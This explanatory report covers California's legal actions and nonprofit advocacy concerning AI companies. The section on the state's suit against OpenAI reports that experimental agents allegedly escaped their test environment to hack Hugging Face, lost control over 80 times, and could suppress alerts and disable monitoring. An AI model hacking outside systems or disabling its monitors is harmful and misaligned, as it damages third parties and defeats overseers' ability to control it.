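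As of early December 2026, no enforcement action under SB 53 appears to have followed either accusation. This doesn't mean that Bonta's office considers them wrong, since it may be investigating, may have decided that other cases matter more, or may prefer not to test a new law on a dispute about paperwork. Still, almost a year without a public case makes the threat of a fine less believable to companies.

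In August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked for more regulation, writing that the rules should go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026). A company can want stricter laws while denying that it broke the current one, but OpenAI's request would be more convincing if it had published the assessments in its own framework.

### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He relied on two laws that are older and broader than SB 53, though only some of their differences from it favour the state.

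| | SB 53 | Unfair competition law | Public nuisance law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state has to show | The company broke its framework or another duty in the act | A business practice was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent | Conduct harms or endangers a considerable number of people |
| What it can get | Up to $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and an order to change | An order to remove the danger |
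| Public case against OpenAI | None known | November 2026 suit | November 2026 suit |

California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. He argues that OpenAI knew its experimental models could hack and behave unpredictably, yet deliberately left out safeguards during testing and used an environment the models could escape. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. He alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs of trouble and learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. OpenAI has admitted that it wasn't monitoring its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

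The unfair competition claim depends partly on OpenAI's promises. Bonta says the company assured the public that it tested its models in secure, constantly monitored environments, when it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". His approach resembles Midas's method but adds a subpoena. It also means that a promise can have legal consequences if it misled people, even if the company didn't make it in a safety framework written for SB 53.

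In its nuisance claim, California argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI could answer that companies have to test dangerous abilities somewhere, and that it is better to find them in a laboratory than after a release. The state would presumably reply that it objects to the poor containment, not the testing.

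Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. His office served a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. He says the company responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it briefed his office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

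OpenAI also complains more broadly that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has found. The complaint has some merit, because Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI. He has sued only OpenAI, and one obvious reason is the scale of the July attack. Even if other companies were equally careless, that wouldn't show that OpenAI had taken enough care.

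The fines may be modest. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though these incidents weren't necessarily cyberattacks or illegal. If a court treated 80 of them as 80 violations and held both defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, responsible for each, the penalty would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted misleading statements or the people they misled. The state also wants a judge to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it operates, which could cost much more than the fines.

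### Did the nonprofits' findings play a part?

Bonta sued two months after Midas's September accusation, but the timing is weak evidence that the accusation led to the lawsuit. The Hugging Face attack would have drawn the state's attention without a watchdog's help. The complaint's opening paragraphs name no outside nonprofit and don't mention SB 53 or the missing risk tiers. They say "OpenAI and third parties" identified the later incidents, but don't name the third parties. They also quote a warning from current and former OpenAI employees.

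Much of the evidence came from OpenAI. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites the company's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and research it published a month later on why more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI lists its detailed public reports among the steps it took after the attack, but other companies may be less open after seeing similar reports used in a lawsuit. A court could reduce that worry by treating voluntary disclosure as a reason for leniency.

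Outside researchers contributed to public knowledge of the incidents, and NPR says the suit mentions some events of the kind they found. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that testimony as background and doesn't attribute it to the complaint. The previous week, four nonprofits, with LASST among their lawyers, had also brought their own unfair-competition case against OpenAI and other developers (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). The two groups of lawyers could have chosen the same broad law independently, particularly after such a prominent attack.

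The suit has also exposed a limit of checking companies from outside. According to the state, the figure of more than 80 losses of control is higher than OpenAI had publicly disclosed or outside researchers had found. Midas could compare every system card with every framework and still miss an incident that OpenAI kept to itself. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the case could produce a fuller account through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side has to hand over evidence. Much of that evidence may never become public if the case settles before trial.

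## Court filings and appeals to attorneys general

California Attorney General Rob Bonta could sue OpenAI because enforcing the state's laws is part of his job. Nonprofits don't have that power, and in most disputes over AI companies they can't sue on their own behalf either. They can argue their position to a judge in an amicus brief, or petition an attorney general to act. Encode, LASST and their allies did both when OpenAI tried to restructure. LASST has since led a brief in a case that could limit how much states can make AI companies disclose.

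### Who can sue over a charity

A charity has no shareholders who can sue its directors for neglecting their interests, and the people it is supposed to help are often too numerous to name. OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, so anyone could sue if every beneficiary had that right. US states therefore leave enforcement mainly to the attorney general. In California, a charity's directors and officers may also sue, as may someone with a contractual or property interest in its assets. An ordinary donation with no conditions attached generally doesn't give the donor the right to sue. The attorney general can also authorise an outsider, called a relator, to bring a case.

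Two attorneys general oversee OpenAI because it is incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California, as WTOP explained in September 2025. Anyone can petition them. Petitioners usually set out the facts, explain why the attorney general has authority, identify the laws they think the charity has broken and ask for specific action. The attorney general doesn't have to answer, and talks with the charity usually stay private, so petitioners may never learn whether their arguments mattered.

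An outsider submits an amicus brief to a judge, who can also ignore it. In a federal trial court, the outsider asks the judge for permission to file. In a federal appeals court, it can file without permission if all the parties consent. The outsider must disclose whether a party helped to write or pay for the brief, and normally must file within seven days after the side it supports has filed. The outsider can't add claims, question witnesses or appeal.

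### OpenAI's original structure and the plan to change it

OpenAI's founders registered it as a nonprofit in December 2015, and its founding certificate dedicated its property irrevocably to charitable purposes. In 2019 it moved its staff and research into a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit's board controlled. The subsidiary had to put the nonprofit's mission ahead of profit. It capped investors' returns, at 100 times the original investment for the first investors, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

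On 27 December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit would own some of the shares and spend the money from them on causes such as health and education, but it would no longer control the company.

OpenAI said it needed far more capital than its founders had imagined, and that investors providing such sums wanted ordinary shares. Anthropic and xAI had already organised as public benefit corporations. OpenAI also promised that its nonprofit would become one of the best-funded charities in history. A charity that can't afford to build advanced AI has little say over how the technology develops, so giving up control for money could arguably serve its mission better than keeping control of a company that was falling behind.

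Investors' behaviour partly supports this. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if the conversion didn't happen in time, which suggests that they cared about it. But OpenAI had already raised billions under the old structure, including $10 billion from Microsoft. Its original mission also didn't require it to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. OpenAI had promised in its charter that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help.

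### Encode's brief in Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued it in federal court in August 2024. He asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers for a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company until trial. In deciding such a request, a judge considers whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether the plaintiff would suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, which side the decision would hurt more, and what the public interest requires. Encode's brief, which LASST helped write, was about the public interest.

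Encode argued that if AGI would transform society, as OpenAI claimed, the public had a strong interest in leaving it under a charity legally bound to put safety first. It said directors of a public benefit corporation would have to balance the mission against shareholders' profits, and the public couldn't enforce the directors' duties. The nonprofit would also lose its power to cancel investors' equity for the sake of safety, and shareholders would have little reason to honour OpenAI's promise to help a rival. Encode therefore thought no price could compensate the public for the nonprofit's loss of control.

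The judge accepted Encode's brief and another from Kathleen Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, who told the court that she was reviewing the plan. In March 2025 the judge refused the injunction but offered an early trial. She noted that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had committed at the start not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves.

The ruling set off an online debate about whether briefs like Encode's are worth writing. A commenter who had worked as a judicial clerk thought judges would mostly ignore them at this stage. He cited Richard Posner, then chief judge of a federal appeals court, who complained in 1997 that most amicus briefs merely repeat one side's arguments. He added that a clerk might tell the judge that a brief about AI catastrophe had nothing to do with whether OpenAI had broken a promise to Musk. Another commenter noted that the court had accepted Encode's brief, but agreed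 that it could look like an attempt to make the court settle a policy question.

The two were probably right about the main dispute, but the judge also had to consider the public interest, and Musk was poorly placed to represent it because he owned a rival company. The former clerk himself thought an outsider could help later, if Musk won and the court had to choose a remedy. At that stage, neither OpenAI nor Musk would be a credible guide to what should happen to the company.

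*Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)* says the brief recast the restructuring as a question of AI safety and set off public campaigning against it. That is more believable than the brief changing the judge's mind, which LASST doesn't claim. Several of the people behind the brief went on to organise Not For Private Gain, the coalition that lobbied the two attorneys general.

### Two campaigns with different demands

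A group of California nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders associated with the San Francisco Foundation petitioned Bonta on 9 April 2025. Their *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) concedes that the 2019 restructuring was technically acceptable, because the nonprofit's board still had clear control, but argues that this control had since proved ineffective. In November 2023 the board fired Altman, but people with a financial interest in OpenAI got him reinstated and replaced several board members. OpenAI had also removed a commitment to open-source research from its stated purpose, although donors had given money under the old wording.

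The petitioners also thought the division of profits endangered OpenAI's tax exemption. They said Microsoft could take up to 75% of profits until it recovered its investment, and the nonprofit would receive nothing for years and then at most 2% for the foreseeable future.

They wanted Bonta to sue, halt the restructuring and move the full value of OpenAI's charitable assets to one or more independent nonprofits. California regulators had done something similar in the 1990s, when they made nonprofit health providers that became for-profit companies fund new foundations. That precedent works well for the money, since a foundation can use the proceeds from a hospital to pay for healthcare, but the proceeds from OpenAI wouldn't let a foundation decide whether OpenAI releases a dangerous model.

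Not For Private Gain, a letter sent to both attorneys general later in April, focused mainly on that second problem. Its signatories, who included former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers, asked the attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in control of OpenAI. They stressed that the existing structure put the mission ahead of profit, gave attorneys general someone to hold to account and reserved AGI for the nonprofit. The San Francisco petitioners instead wanted a fully funded charity independent of OpenAI.

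OpenAI abandoned its original plan on 5 May. The nonprofit would keep control, but the subsidiary would still become a public benefit corporation. OpenAI said it made this decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general.

Not For Private Gain objected a week later that "control" might now mean little more than choosing the company's directors. In August, it organised a public letter with The Midas Project and EyesOnOpenAI, the new name of the San Francisco Foundation's coalition. Encode's *New open letter raises the pressure on OpenAI to answer key questions* (2025) reports more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and nine former OpenAI team members. The signatories asked seven questions, including whether the company would still have a legal duty to put its mission first, what would happen to the profit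 caps and whether the nonprofit's directors had financial conflicts.

In September, Bonta and Jennings told OpenAI that they had serious concerns about ChatGPT's safety after the deaths of users, including a California teenager who killed himself. They wrote that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that they would enforce this requirement. The warning carried unusual weight because OpenAI's restructuring still needed their approval.

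### What the attorneys general obtained

The restructuring went ahead on 28 October 2025, when Jennings issued a statement saying she didn't object and Bonta signed an agreement with OpenAI. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

| What the campaigners wanted | Result |
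|---|---|
| The nonprofit stays in control | Partly. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them |
| A legal duty to put the mission first | Only on safety and security, where directors may not weigh shareholders' financial interests |
| Power to stop a dangerous release | Yes. It belongs to a safety committee of the Foundation |
| A nonprofit board independent of the company | Mostly no. The boards overlap, but at least two Foundation directors must be off the company's board within a year |
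| Caps on investors' profits | No |
| AGI reserved for the nonprofit | No |
| Assets moved to an independent charity | No |
| A lawsuit to halt the restructuring | No |

OpenAI also promised to stay in California and to give the attorneys general notice of major changes to its governance.

The safety conditions are the campaigners' best result. Without them, directors could have weighed the drawbacks of delaying a risky model against the danger of releasing it. But nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. If they approve a risky release as company directors, they may be reluctant to reverse it as Foundation directors. The head of the safety committee, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, which reduces this problem a little.

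The financial terms are harder to judge. The Foundation will do much better with 26% than with the 2% the petitioners described, unless OpenAI becomes so profitable that investors would have reached their caps. In that case, the old structure would have given most of the extra money to the charity. The Foundation also received a right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which makes up for some of that loss. People who expected AGI to create unprecedented wealth had the most reason to object to removing the caps.

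### How much the groups changed

LASST says its work helped persuade OpenAI to drop the first plan. This claim has some independent support, since OpenAI mentioned civic leaders when explaining its decision, and WTOP reported that the company changed course after discussions with the attorneys general and "other nonprofit groups".

The attorneys general probably mattered much more than the nonprofits because they, unlike the nonprofits, could have gone to court to stop the conversion. Jennings was already reviewing the plan when she filed her brief, three days after Encode filed its own, so the April letters didn't start her review. Musk's lawsuit put more pressure on OpenAI by threatening an early trial. In February 2025, investors he led offered about $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, which made it harder for OpenAI to argue that control was worth much less.

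The groups may have had more influence on the conditions than on the decision to keep nonprofit control. State charity lawyers know about valuations and conflicts of interest, but they had little reason to be experts on a charter clause about AGI or the work of a safety committee, which former OpenAI employees could explain. The condition that directors consider only the mission on safety matters addresses a concern Encode raised in its brief. An attorney general's staff could have come up with it independently, and the correspondence that might show whether they did isn't public.

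Without the campaigns, the two states would very likely still have demanded a fair price and some continuing oversight. But they might have accepted a rich charity that did not control the company, which is roughly what California had accepted from its health providers.

### Musk loses, and the petitions continue

Musk's suit reached trial in spring 2026. OpenAI had subpoenaed several nonprofits during the case, partly to ask whether Musk was behind them. Musk wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

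On 18 May, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it at once and dismissed his claims. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (International Business Times, 2026) gives cut-off dates between August 2021 and August 2022 for his three claims, and the jury found that any harm had occurred before those dates. Musk said he had understood OpenAI's transformation only in 2023. OpenAI replied that he had been close enough to know much sooner, and called the case an attempt to sabotage a competitor.

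The jury therefore didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk promised to appeal for that reason, saying the result would encourage people to loot charities. Encode's argument about the public interest had no bearing on the deadline that decided the case. The deadline would have been less of a problem for an attorney general, because California gives the state ten years to enforce a charitable trust. But Bonta has already approved the restructuring, and his November suit over the Hugging Face attack relies on other laws.

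A week after the verdict, EyesOnOpenAI petitioned Attorney General Bonta again, asking him to investigate OpenAI's agreement to buy computing infrastructure from Cerebras, a chip company. Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that Cerebras's website listed Altman, Brockman, OpenAI director Adam D'Angelo and co-founder Ilya Sutskever as investors. The coalition called this evidence of self-dealing and asked Bonta to obtain documents and check whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office.

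The investments are a good reason to ask questions but don't show that anyone acted improperly. A board can often approve a deal with a company that a director partly owns if the director discloses the interest and stays out of the decision, and the price is fair. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024, so his shares matter less. The coalition relied on a section of California's nonprofit law, but OpenAI could answer that its Foundation is a Delaware corporation and that a for-profit company was buying the equipment. Bonta, unlike the coalition, could ask for the board's records to see who knew what.

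### xAI stops being a public benefit corporation

LASST discovered that xAI is no longer a public benefit corporation, which is relevant to how much protection OpenAI's new corporate form provides. Musk set up xAI in Nevada, and state records show that it had given up the status by May 2024, about three months before he sued OpenAI in federal court for abandoning its public mission.

The owners of a public benefit corporation can give up that status. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, a majority shareholder vote can be enough. While a company keeps the status, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue its directors for failing to balance profit with the public benefit. LASST concluded that public benefit status isn't a robust way to ensure safe AI.

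That conclusion is right about the form alone, but OpenAI also has a foundation that chooses its directors, and the company must notify two attorneys general before making major changes. It therefore couldn't drop its public commitments as quietly as xAI did. The finding supports the October conditions more than it undermines OpenAI's present structure.

### California's training-data law and the right to stay silent

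LASST and xAI are on opposite sides of a free-speech case over California's AB 2013. The law requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train AI systems available to Californians. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the data's sources, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. Developers don't have to release the data or their source code.

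xAI sued Bonta on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It made three constitutional arguments: that the law forces it to speak, that it takes valuable property without compensation and that it is too vague.

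The free-speech argument matters most for other AI laws. The First Amendment protects companies' right to stay silent as well as their right to speak, but courts give less protection to commercial speech, such as advertising. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that a court might apply.

| Test | When it applies | What the state must show | Who wants it here |
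|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what someone says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | xAI |
| *Central Hudson*, or intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary | The trial judge used it |
| *Zauderer* | Required commercial disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | California and LASST |

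Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny and usually survive *Zauderer*, so choosing the test goes a long way towards deciding the case.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training disclosure law on 4 March 2026. He found that the summaries it requires were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare AI models. He was inclined to apply the *Zauderer* test but chose the stricter *Central Hudson* test, because the Supreme Court has mostly used *Zauderer* for misleading adverts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his warning that xAI still had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" once both sides had presented more evidence.

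According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, Bernal found the trade-secret claim too general because xAI hadn't shown what was special about its own datasets. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries without suing, which makes the claimed harm harder to believe, though xAI may still have something to protect.

### The arguments on appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. It had set out its view of compelled speech in March, in xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which it filed in a Supreme Court case about Oregon's drug-pricing law. (Companies use amicus briefs too.) It argued that commercial speech covers only proposals to do business, such as adverts, and that a company forced to publish information isn't proposing anything. It also wanted *Zauderer* confined mainly to correcting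 misleading adverts.

Its most persuasive argument was that a state could require companies to disclose almost anything if useful product information always counted as commercial speech and informing consumers always justified the requirement. Shoppers might like to know, for example, how Rolex sets its prices or how many hours junior bankers work at Goldman Sachs. xAI compared its training data to Coca-Cola's secret formula and said that forced disclosure would help rivals and reduce the incentive to develop new training methods.

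LASST answered in July for a coalition of 29 organisations and individuals, including Encode, Secure AI Project, The Tech Oversight Project and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. Its *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) compares the summaries to ingredient labels. It argues that a company's wish to stay silent can't be enough to defeat a disclosure law, because drug companies would rather not list dangerous interactions and food companies would rather not list saturated fat. It also notes that xAI's lawyers had compared training data to ingredients while arguing about trade secrets at a February hearing.

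The coalition cited earlier Ninth Circuit rulings that apply *Zauderer* well beyond misleading adverts, including one on mobile-phone radiation warnings. It distinguished AB 2013 from a California law that the same court had blocked in 2024. That law made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and misinformation. The coalition argued that this forced companies to reveal opinions on divisive subjects, whereas AB 2013 lets AI developers describe their data in their own words and add any context they like.

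Some of the required topics are less like ingredients, because developers must explain how their data serves the system's purpose and why they cleaned it. LASST says nobody finds these explanations controversial, which is probably true, but they require more than a list of facts.

LASST's best answer to the worry about limits is that *Zauderer* still forbids unduly burdensome demands. According to the summary of the brief in Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), xAI had identified no concrete burden and had already complied without apparent harm. The coalition also named people who would use the information, such as parents who might want to know whether a chatbot was trained on datasets known to contain child abuse images, and financial advisers, who have a duty to understand the tools they rely on.

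The Knight First Amendment Institute, the Center for Investigative Reporting and others filed briefs on the same side. Several briefs defending one law could easily repeat one another, which Posner complained about. A free-speech institute's support for a disclosure law may still influence judges, because they might expect it to side with the speaker.

### What the case could mean for SB 53

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warned that a broad ruling for xAI could threaten the disclosure rules in SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Ben Rashkovich of LASST said that even unsuccessful lawsuits are disruptive, because laws might "pause" and "unpause" unpredictably while companies seek injunctions.

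A victory for California wouldn't make SB 53 safe from legal challenge. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask companies for facts and not judgments. SB 53 requires companies to disclose facts, such as whether an outside evaluator tested a model, but also their assessments of catastrophic risk, which are largely judgments. The Ninth Circuit has already blocked a California law that made online services report the risks their products posed to children, partly because the law required them to give opinions about harmful content.

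California could reply that SB 53 lets companies set their own standards and describe risks in their own words. The law's requirement to report confidentially to the state should also be easier to defend than its public disclosure requirements, since xAI itself distinguishes reporting to a government from publishing. If courts struck down only the public disclosure requirements, state officials would still receive incident reports, but Midas would have much less to check.

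The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI and mentioned their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). California could cite those precedents without LASST's help, so the hearing doesn't show that LASST's brief made a difference. The court hadn't published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*), and AB 2013 remains in force.

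Even a clear win for California might not last, because the Supreme Court may review the drug-price decision that xAI criticised in its Supreme Court brief. In June the Court asked the federal government for its view of that case, which it does for only about a dozen of the thousands of petitions it receives each term. Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge*, read the request as a sign that the justices were thinking about taking the case. If they do and narrow the definition of commercial speech, California may have to defend AB 2013 again under a stricter test.

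## OpenAI's subpoenas to its nonprofit critics

Between August and October 2025, while Musk's lawsuit was heading for trial, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk or another competitor was behind them. The groups said it was trying to intimidate them.

### How a subpoena to an outsider works

In a US federal lawsuit, lawyers for either side can issue a subpoena demanding evidence from people and organisations that aren't part of the case, without asking a judge first. A subpoena can require the recipient to hand over documents, including private emails and text messages, or to answer questions under oath. The evidence has to be relevant to a claim or defence in the case, and the work of producing it has to be proportionate to its value.

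A recipient who thinks a demand for documents goes too far can send a written objection, usually within 14 days. The side that wants the disputed documents must then get a court order to obtain them. The recipient can also ask a judge to cancel or narrow the subpoena, but this costs more than objecting. A recipient who ignores a subpoena risks being held in contempt.

Meta went through this process in the same case. OpenAI said Musk had tried to enlist Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in his bid to buy OpenAI. According to Quartz, OpenAI served its subpoena on Meta on 18 June 2025, and Meta objected 14 days later, on 2 July. After the two sides conferred four times, OpenAI asked the judge to make Meta comply. Meta called the request "overly burdensome" and said OpenAI should ask the companies that had actually joined the bid (Fortune, 2025).

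Objecting is therefore fairly cheap if the other side gives up, but can become expensive if it doesn't.

### Who received the subpoenas

The known recipients were Encode, Midas, LASST, the San Francisco Foundation, the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group Ekō and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI). Only Encode had filed anything in the case, though LASST had helped write Encode's brief.

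OpenAI sent separate subpoenas to Encode and to Nathan Calvin personally (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*). A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner.

On 19 August, a process server from Smoking Gun Investigations, an Oklahoma firm, knocked on Tyler Johnston's door. Johnston was in California, and his roommate texted him about the visit. Field reported that two 15-page subpoenas, one for Johnston and one for Midas, eventually arrived by email. Landymore's headline about OpenAI representatives going to critics' houses with "threats and demands" makes the visit sound more sinister than it was, since the visitor was a contractor delivering legal papers.

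Delivering a subpoena in person is normal. Musk's side tried 11 times to serve a former interim chief executive of OpenAI before a judge let it use FedEx, according to *Musk Accuses OpenAI Ex-Exec Of Subpoena 'Cat And Mouse'* (Eslinger, 2025). Calvin's stronger complaint was that he received a personal subpoena at all. He thought OpenAI could have argued that it was acting in good faith if it had only asked Encode about its funders and any contact with Musk, but it also asked for his private messages.

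### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later published the company's document requests to Calvin. Zvi's *OpenAI #15* reproduces all nine, and the table combines two of them.

| Documents requested | Limited to possible ties with Musk? |
|---|---|
| Musk's involvement in founding Encode | Yes |
| Gifts, loans or investments from Musk | Yes |
| Musk's involvement in the August open letter to OpenAI | Yes |
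| Coordination or communications about OpenAI with Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute | Partly |
| Musk's bid for OpenAI, or anyone else's | Partly |
| All of Encode's funding sources, with amounts and dates | No |
| Everything about OpenAI's governance or structure, and possible changes to it | No |
| Everything about SB 53 or its potential effect on OpenAI | No |

The SB 53 request was broad enough to cover Calvin's messages to legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. California lawmakers were still debating the bill, so the documents could have shown OpenAI how the sponsors planned to pass it and who was helping them.

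OpenAI asked Midas about all its funding and for all its documents on OpenAI's governance, but didn't mention SB 53. The governance request posed a greater risk to Midas than the funding request, because *The OpenAI Files* drew on confidential conversations with former employees. OpenAI reportedly asked LASST for everything it had on SB 1047 and on AB 501, a California bill that might have blocked the restructuring.

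The San Francisco Foundation also received a request for everything connected to OpenAI's structure. Judith Bell, its chief impact officer, said the foundation had told OpenAI's representatives months earlier that it had no financial or other relationship with Musk. She called the subpoena a "fishing expedition" to learn the foundation's strategy.

### OpenAI's reasons

The subpoenas were relevant to the lawsuit. In April 2025, OpenAI had filed counterclaims accusing Musk of harassing the company (OpenAI, 2025). Secret payments from Musk to OpenAI's critics could have been evidence for that accusation.

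Kwon said Encode was one of the first outside groups to support Musk in court and hadn't fully disclosed its funding. He found it strange that an AI safety organisation would side with Musk, and wanted to know whether it was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. He gave a similar reason for subpoenaing the other groups, saying several, some newly formed, had run campaigns backing Musk's opposition to the restructuring.

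He said subpoenas were a routine way to gather facts and didn't accuse Encode or Calvin of anything. He also said that OpenAI's outside law firm had used its usual delivery company, and that deputies often work part-time as process servers. He had also heard that someone called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. According to Futurism, Calvin got strange calls for several days before the visit, which may be the same calls.

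Kwon answered the criticism about SB 53 by saying that lawyers normally start by asking for "all" documents and then negotiate. He said OpenAI hadn't opposed the bill and had only suggested ways to harmonise it with other standards. In a letter to Governor Newsom's office, OpenAI suggested treating companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a US federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice. Goldman reports Calvin's view that this could have exempted OpenAI from important requirements. On either account, OpenAI had an interest in the bill unrelated to Musk.

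Another OpenAI lawyer, Ann O'Leary, said the main aim was to find out who funded the groups and whether those donors owned shares in competitors. The question was reasonable, since Encode's largest known donor, Jaan Tallinn, had been an early investor in Anthropic. But his grant was already on a public list, and OpenAI's counterclaims were against Musk, not Anthropic's investors.

The evidence of a link between CANI and Musk was thin. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that OpenAI was suspicious of CANI, whose chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, said the street used to be called Tesla Street.

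### Encode refuses, and OpenAI staff object

Encode formally objected and refused to hand over documents, saying Musk didn't fund it. Calvin said OpenAI never replied. Kwon said the two sides' lawyers had been civil, and that Calvin's lawyer had denied having some of the documents and refused to provide others. Both accounts could be true if Kwon was counting Encode's objection as part of the exchange.

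Calvin said little about the SB 53 request while the bill was pending, because he didn't want a fight between Encode and OpenAI to distract from the bill's merits. He published his account on 10 October, after Newsom had signed SB 53. Johnston then gave his own account. He said that if simply asked about Musk's money, he would happily have answered "man I wish", and that Midas's tax return showed it had brought in less than $75,000 the previous year.

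Johnston suspected that OpenAI wanted to bury his group in paperwork just before the attorneys general decided whether to allow the restructuring. The court's timetable is a simpler explanation for the timing of the subpoenas, though it doesn't explain why OpenAI asked for so much. The judge had offered an early trial, so the parties had to gather their evidence quickly, and that stage had ended by the time Kwon replied to Calvin.

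Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later helped with the Not For Private Gain letter, criticised the subpoenas but accepted that OpenAI could ask outsiders about Musk's alleged harassment if its requests were well founded and narrow. He said companies very rarely subpoena nonprofits for filing amicus briefs, and that OpenAI hadn't subpoenaed Delaware's attorney general, who had also filed one. The recipients he knew of had all campaigned against the restructuring.

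Some people at OpenAI were also unhappy. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. He thought that Musk was out to get OpenAI but that the company could fight him using public information. He didn't want OpenAI to become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", and warned that abuses of power can grow out of many small decisions that nobody challenges.

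The journalist Timothy Lee, who had covered similar cases for 20 years, said he had never heard of a company behaving this way. He thought OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them, which is plausible because some of the requests were carelessly broad. But Kwon didn't offer that excuse and defended the subpoenas as normal.

### What the court decided

No court appears to have ruled on the subpoenas to the nonprofits. OpenAI could have asked a judge to make Encode comply, as it did with Meta, but there is no sign that it did.

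The closest ruling concerned evidence about Musk's bid, which the court had treated as relevant in July 2025. In late August, Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI already had his documents and that its "expansive discovery" had no bearing on the current phase of the case (Malay Mail, 2025). A magistrate judge then blocked further demands about the bid and Meta's role in it until later, according to Koenig (2025). The court said it was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening".

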